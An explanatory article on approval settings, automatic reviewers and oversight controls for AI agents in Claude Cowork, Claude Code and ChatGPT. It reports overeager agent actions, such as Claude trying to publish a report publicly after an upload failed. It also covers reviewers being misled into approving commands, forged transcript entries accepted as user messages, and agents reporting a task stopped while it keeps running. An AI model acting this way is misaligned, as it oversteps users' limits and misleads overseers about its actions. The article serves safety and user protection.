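Anthropic's approach to approval has changed quickly. When it brought Cowork to phones in July 2026, it promised that "Nothing ships until you've reviewed and approved it." In late October it began making auto mode, in which a model reviews most actions instead of the user, the default in most Claude apps (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

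### What the approval settings do

Cowork combines an approval mode for the whole task with a permission for each connector tool, such as the tool that sends Gmail messages. The table is based on the late November version of Anthropic's guide.

| Permission for the tool | Manual mode | Auto mode | Skip mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Runs | Runs, usually with no automated check | Runs |
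| Needs approval | Asks the user | Runs unless the automated check flags it | Runs |
| Always ask | Asks the user | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| Blocked | Doesn't run | Doesn't run | Doesn't run |

In Auto mode, a tool set to "Needs approval" goes through an automated check. Setting it to "Always allow" skips that check unless the connector marks the tool as destructive. Neither setting normally interrupts the photographer, so choosing "Always allow" removes a safeguard and spares her few interruptions.

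Auto is becoming the default approval mode on individual and Team plans, while Enterprise plans mostly start in Manual. A scheduled task has its own approval mode, which the user picks when setting it up, so changing the mode in a chat may not change it for a weekly report scheduled last month.

ChatGPT has two sets of controls, one for work on the user's own computer and one for connected apps. OpenAI describes the first in *权限* ("Permissions") and the second in *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*.

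| Where it applies | Setting | What ChatGPT can do without asking the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user's computer | Ask for approval | Edit files in its workspace and run routine commands |
| The user's computer | Auto-review | The same, plus anything that a reviewing model approves |
| The user's computer | Full access | Edit any file and run commands with internet access |
| Connected apps | Always ask | Nothing |
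| Connected apps | Allow read actions | Read information |
| Connected apps | Allow low-risk actions | Take actions that OpenAI counts as low-risk |
| Connected apps | Allow all actions | Take any action the app supports |

When the photographer closes her laptop, local work stops, so she depends on the app settings. "Allow read actions" would let ChatGPT collect her invoices overnight but make it wait for her approval before emailing the total.

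A few actions need the user's consent in every mode. Cowork asks before it permanently deletes a file, though overwriting a correct spreadsheet with a wrong one may not count as deletion. Anthropic says Claude also needs approval for every action on certain websites.

OpenAI is less definite, listing actions that may need extra review, including sending a message, changing who can see a file, and buying something. ChatGPT may also refuse a sensitive action without giving the user a chance to approve it. When ChatGPT controls programs on the screen, the user has to approve each app even with Auto-review on, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

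### Do people read what they approve?

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most of those requests are probably for harmless commands, so the figure alone proves little. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before it starts work. They may read plans more carefully or find more to disagree with in them.

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and 110 would have got past both the testers and auto mode.

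As testers tired, the share of dangerous commands they refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, so real users may well be more careful. Even if real users caught three times as many of the commands, that would be about 41%, less than half of auto mode's rate. The result may also apply less well to office work, because the photographer can judge "send this email to your accountant" more easily than a line of code.

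Anthropic also looked at real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

### How often automatic reviewers get it wrong

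An automatic reviewer is a separate model that approves or blocks an agent's proposed actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* presents it as a remedy for approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

Many of the actions a reviewer has to catch involve no attacker. At Anthropic, Claude once tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after failing to upload it to a company drive. Auto mode stopped the attempt. Researchers call such actions "overeager" because, to finish the job, the agent goes further than the user wanted.

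Published error rates vary widely. The blog gu-log (2026) lists Anthropic's figures from March. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes the outside test that produced the highest rate.

| Test | Harmful actions the reviewer missed | Other actions it blocked |
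|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, March: real overeager actions | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 real actions |
| Claude Code, March: invented data leaks | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not part of this test |
| Claude Code, August: commands from the tester study | 11% of 1,053 | Not part of this test |
| Codex, April: invented overeager actions | 9.7% | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
| Claude Code, outside test: vague instructions | 81% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |

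The 17% rests on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. It also reflects a choice to block far less legitimate work, even though the full system then misses more overeager actions. The reviewer's first stage alone missed just 6.6% of those actions but wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. The newsletter Resilient Cyber repeats Anthropic's warning that people should still check the agent's actions carefully on systems where a mistake would be serious.

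The outside test used maintenance jobs, such as cancelling tasks and deleting old files, and varied how specific the instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do. Another Claude model labelled each action as risky or harmless, with some human checking. Some actions never reached the last level of review. Among the 160 that did, the reviewer still missed 70.3% of the risky ones.

That test used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer. In a later trial with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, the reviewer missed 7% of deliberately hostile actions, down from 12%. I would still not dismiss the 81%, because people often write vague instructions.

 

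"Tidy up my receipts folder" leaves both the agent and the reviewer guessing about what the photographer wants to keep.

Auto-review can reduce how often an agent has to wait for its user, according to OpenAI. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Without Auto-review, each of the other 720 would have interrupted a person. Auto-review approved 713 and refused 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, so it stopped to ask the user only three times.

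But the reviewer never looked at the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox. If a hijacked agent changed a supplier's account number in a spreadsheet there, nothing would trigger a review. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge this gap and add that their own testers misled Auto-review into approving commands. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an October study of coding agents, points to one likely reason: a reviewing model reads text that the agent controls.

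All these figures concern coding. Anthropic says its August results apply specifically to Claude Code, so they are only a rough guide to how well Cowork's reviewer would judge an email to an accountant.

A wrongly blocked action rarely ends a job. If 0.4% of actions are wrongly blocked, a task with 300 independent actions has about a 70% chance of at least one mistaken block, but Claude usually looks for another route. Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If it is running with no user to ask, the session ends instead, according to BestHub's *Claude Code Auto Mode Eliminates Manual Approvals*.

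### Deciding before the run

The main alternative is to settle every permission in advance and have the task fail visibly if it needs anything else. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes an open-source program built for this. The program checks each tool call against rules outside the model and returns "allow", "ask" or "refuse". At night there is nobody to ask, so the owner has to sort everything into "allow" or "refuse" beforehand.

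Their example is a digest, such as a nightly summary of changes to a project:

1. A scheduler starts the run at a set time and creates a new folder for that date.
2. The agent receives a fixed task, a short list of tools and a maximum number of turns.
3. It reads the chosen sources and writes the summary to a file called digest.md.
4. It ends its reply with a line in an exact format that gives the file's name and the number of items.
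5. A separate program looks for that line. If the line is missing, or the agent ran out of turns or couldn't finish because of a refused action, the run fails and the scheduler can alert the owner.

This avoids the problem with Claude Code's misleading green tick, but it doesn't prove that the summary is accurate, since an agent can report twelve items and get all twelve wrong. Jin and colleagues haven't measured how well Agentao enforces its rules or how often it stops useful work.

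Their example of a customer support agent shows how an advance rule can go wrong. The agent may send a reply only if its stated confidence is at least 0.9. But the model supplies that number, so a misled model could report 0.95. A rule that permits email to one named address doesn't have this weakness.

The photographer can get part of the way there in Cowork:

| Limit | Her rule for the 2 a.m. report | Closest setting in Cowork |
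|---|---|---|
| Tools | Search Gmail, read the budget, write a draft | Allow those tools and block the rest |
| Folders | Nothing on the laptop | Leave the folder out of the task |
| Recipients | Only the accountant | Allow drafts and block the tool that sends email |
| Spending | None | Connect no payment service |
| Result | A count of documents from each source | An instruction in the saved prompt |

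Cowork's permissions apply to a whole tool, so permission to send email covers any recipient. If the agent only drafts the email, the photographer has to press "Send" in the morning, but she can check the address and the total first. If an agent has to buy something overnight, a prepaid card with a low balance sets a spending limit that the agent can't change.

The method in the last row is the weakest because the model may ignore an instruction in its prompt. Jin and colleagues assume that written instructions are never a reliable security boundary.

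Blocking a tool affects her other tasks too. To give permission to just one scheduled task, she can set that task to Manual, run it once while she is there, and choose "Allow for all scheduled runs" in Claude's permission prompt for the tool.

In April, Claude Code's scheduled cloud tasks included every connector the user had set up unless the user removed it, according to Anthropic. A task that only needed to read bug reports could therefore reach the user's email if it was connected. The default for code was much tighter, and Claude could push changes only to branches whose names began with "claude/".

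### Approving from a phone

A user who is away but awake can approve actions by phone. If Claude needs permission, it sends a notification and the user can tell it to go ahead, as Engadget's *Now you can direct Anthropic's Claude Cowork AI from your phone* reported in July. ChatGPT shows a card that names the app and describes the proposed action. People who speak to ChatGPT Work on the web or a phone still have to tap the card, because OpenAI doesn't accept spoken approval there.

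The photographer could answer a request between the ceremony and the speeches at a wedding, but she would probably give it only a few seconds, and she can't tell from the card whether Claude added up the invoices correctly. If the request involves money, she is better off waiting until she can open the session and check the work.

The options next to "Allow once" are a bigger risk because they also approve later actions. In ChatGPT, "Allow low-risk actions" approves the current request and future low-risk ones from the same connected account. Some personal accounts also offer "Always allow", but OpenAI withholds it from members of company workspaces and for actions that need extra safety review. In Cowork, choosing "Always allow" on a phone overrides the user's earlier "Always ask" setting. If the photographer taps it in a hurry at the wedding, the agent could stop asking for approval of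 every later email.

To undo this in Cowork, she opens "Customize", then "Connectors", selects Gmail and changes the tool's setting under "Permissions". In ChatGPT, she opens the connected account under "Apps" or "Plugins" in Settings and restores the default.

Changing a permission in ChatGPT doesn't disconnect the app. To end its access, a user has to disconnect the account, and can often remove the link in the other service's settings too. In Claude, "Always ask" covers only the chosen tool, so Claude may be able to get the same information through another tool without asking.

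### Checking what happened

Cowork's "Scheduled" page lists past runs, and the user can open each one on any device. The agent's summary is a poor place to start checking, because a hijacked or mistaken agent may leave out what went wrong. The photographer would learn more from her Sent folder, the version history of her budget spreadsheet and the number of invoices that arrived that week.

Companies get more detailed records. Anthropic lets Team and Enterprise customers send a live record of tool calls, file access and approval decisions to their own monitoring systems using the OpenTelemetry standard, but warns that this doesn't replace formal audit logs. Customers' own software can also retrieve records of Cowork sessions through Anthropic's Compliance API. OpenAI says it logs every call to a connected app. Its own Compliance API includes scheduled tasks, but not the links employees use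 to share them.

These records matter more in the cloud, where a company's endpoint security software can't monitor the agent. Anthropic has begun to close a similar gap in local sessions with a macOS and Windows beta that lets a company run its security sensor inside Cowork's virtual machine. The beta doesn't cover the cloud, so if an agent there emails a client list to a stranger, the security team has to find out from Anthropic's records or the email provider's.

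Records that a local agent keeps about itself are less trustworthy. Li and colleagues added a forged entry to the saved transcripts of Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, three coding agents that run in a terminal. When they resumed the sessions, all three programs treated the entry as a message from the user. A transcript that shows the owner approving a payment is therefore weak evidence that the owner approved it. A company that may have to establish what a user approved should store its records where the agent can't change them.

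### What administrators can switch off

Administrators can turn off some of the riskier settings for everyone. Anthropic lets them disable cloud sessions, auto mode or both. It also ignores employees' saved "Always allow" choices for connector tools that can change data, unless an administrator allows those choices to apply. This default is cautious, but it may leave an overnight task waiting for someone to approve a spreadsheet edit.

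A company can also require a trusted device and a recent sign-in for cloud sessions, according to Anthropic. Without this rule, a thief with an employee's password might open a session from their own laptop and tell the agent to search the company's email. The rule applies to every cloud session in the organisation, including those employees open on their phones.

Administrators can choose which actions an app offers and whether new ones turn on automatically, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*. For example, a company could let ChatGPT read a shared calendar but not change it. Enterprise, Edu and healthcare workspaces can't use event-triggered tasks until an administrator allows these tasks.

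Employees can get around company settings by connecting a work account to a personal ChatGPT subscription. Enterprise customers can ask OpenAI to block this for supported apps, including Gmail and Slack. The block doesn't remove connections that employees have already made.

### Stopping a task

A user can stop a Cowork session from any device, and can pause or delete a scheduled task to prevent future runs. Stopping doesn't reverse what the agent has already done. If Claude has renamed 30 of 60 invoices when the photographer stops it, the folder is left with two naming systems. Databases solve this with transactions, which undo a half-finished job. Li and colleagues list transactions among the protections that today's agents lack.

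A program can keep running after the agent reports stopping it. When a coding agent starts a long job, it may launch a small wrapper program that then launches the real one. The task number the agent keeps refers to the wrapper. If the user asks the agent to stop the task, it can end the wrapper and report success while the real program keeps copying or deleting files.

Their experiments tested whether this can happen, not how often, and covered only agents running on the user's own computer. Anyone who stops a local agent because it is doing damage should look for leftover programs in Activity Monitor on a Mac or Task Manager on Windows, or restart the computer. In the cloud, destroying the sandbox should end everything inside it, but it won't recall an email the agent has sent or cancel a job it has started on another service.

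The ability to stop an agent mid-task is of little use overnight unless someone is on duty or an alert wakes them. A small business without night staff can get some of the benefit from a program, such as Agentao, that limits how many turns the agent may take.

### Who answers for the result

Anthropic tells Cowork users that they remain responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, including sending messages, making purchases and running scheduled tasks. They are also responsible for following other websites' rules on automated visitors. Employers and universities may tell their own users the same. Dartmouth, for example, tells its users in *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* that they are responsible for the messages Claude sends and the files it changes.

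A provider's help page doesn't determine what a court would decide, but existing law gives an absent user little protection. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets software form a contract for its user even if no person reviewed what it did. If the photographer's agent orders 500 photo albums at 2 a.m., she can't rely on having been asleep to get out of the contract.

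A business can also be held responsible when its software misleads a customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts and concerned a chatbot answering questions, but a photographer whose agent quotes a client the wrong price could face a similar argument.

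Claims against the company that made the agent are harder. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It lets individuals claim compensation for data that a defective product destroys or corrupts, but excludes data used for professional purposes. A European photographer might have a claim over lost family pictures, but not over those of her clients' weddings.
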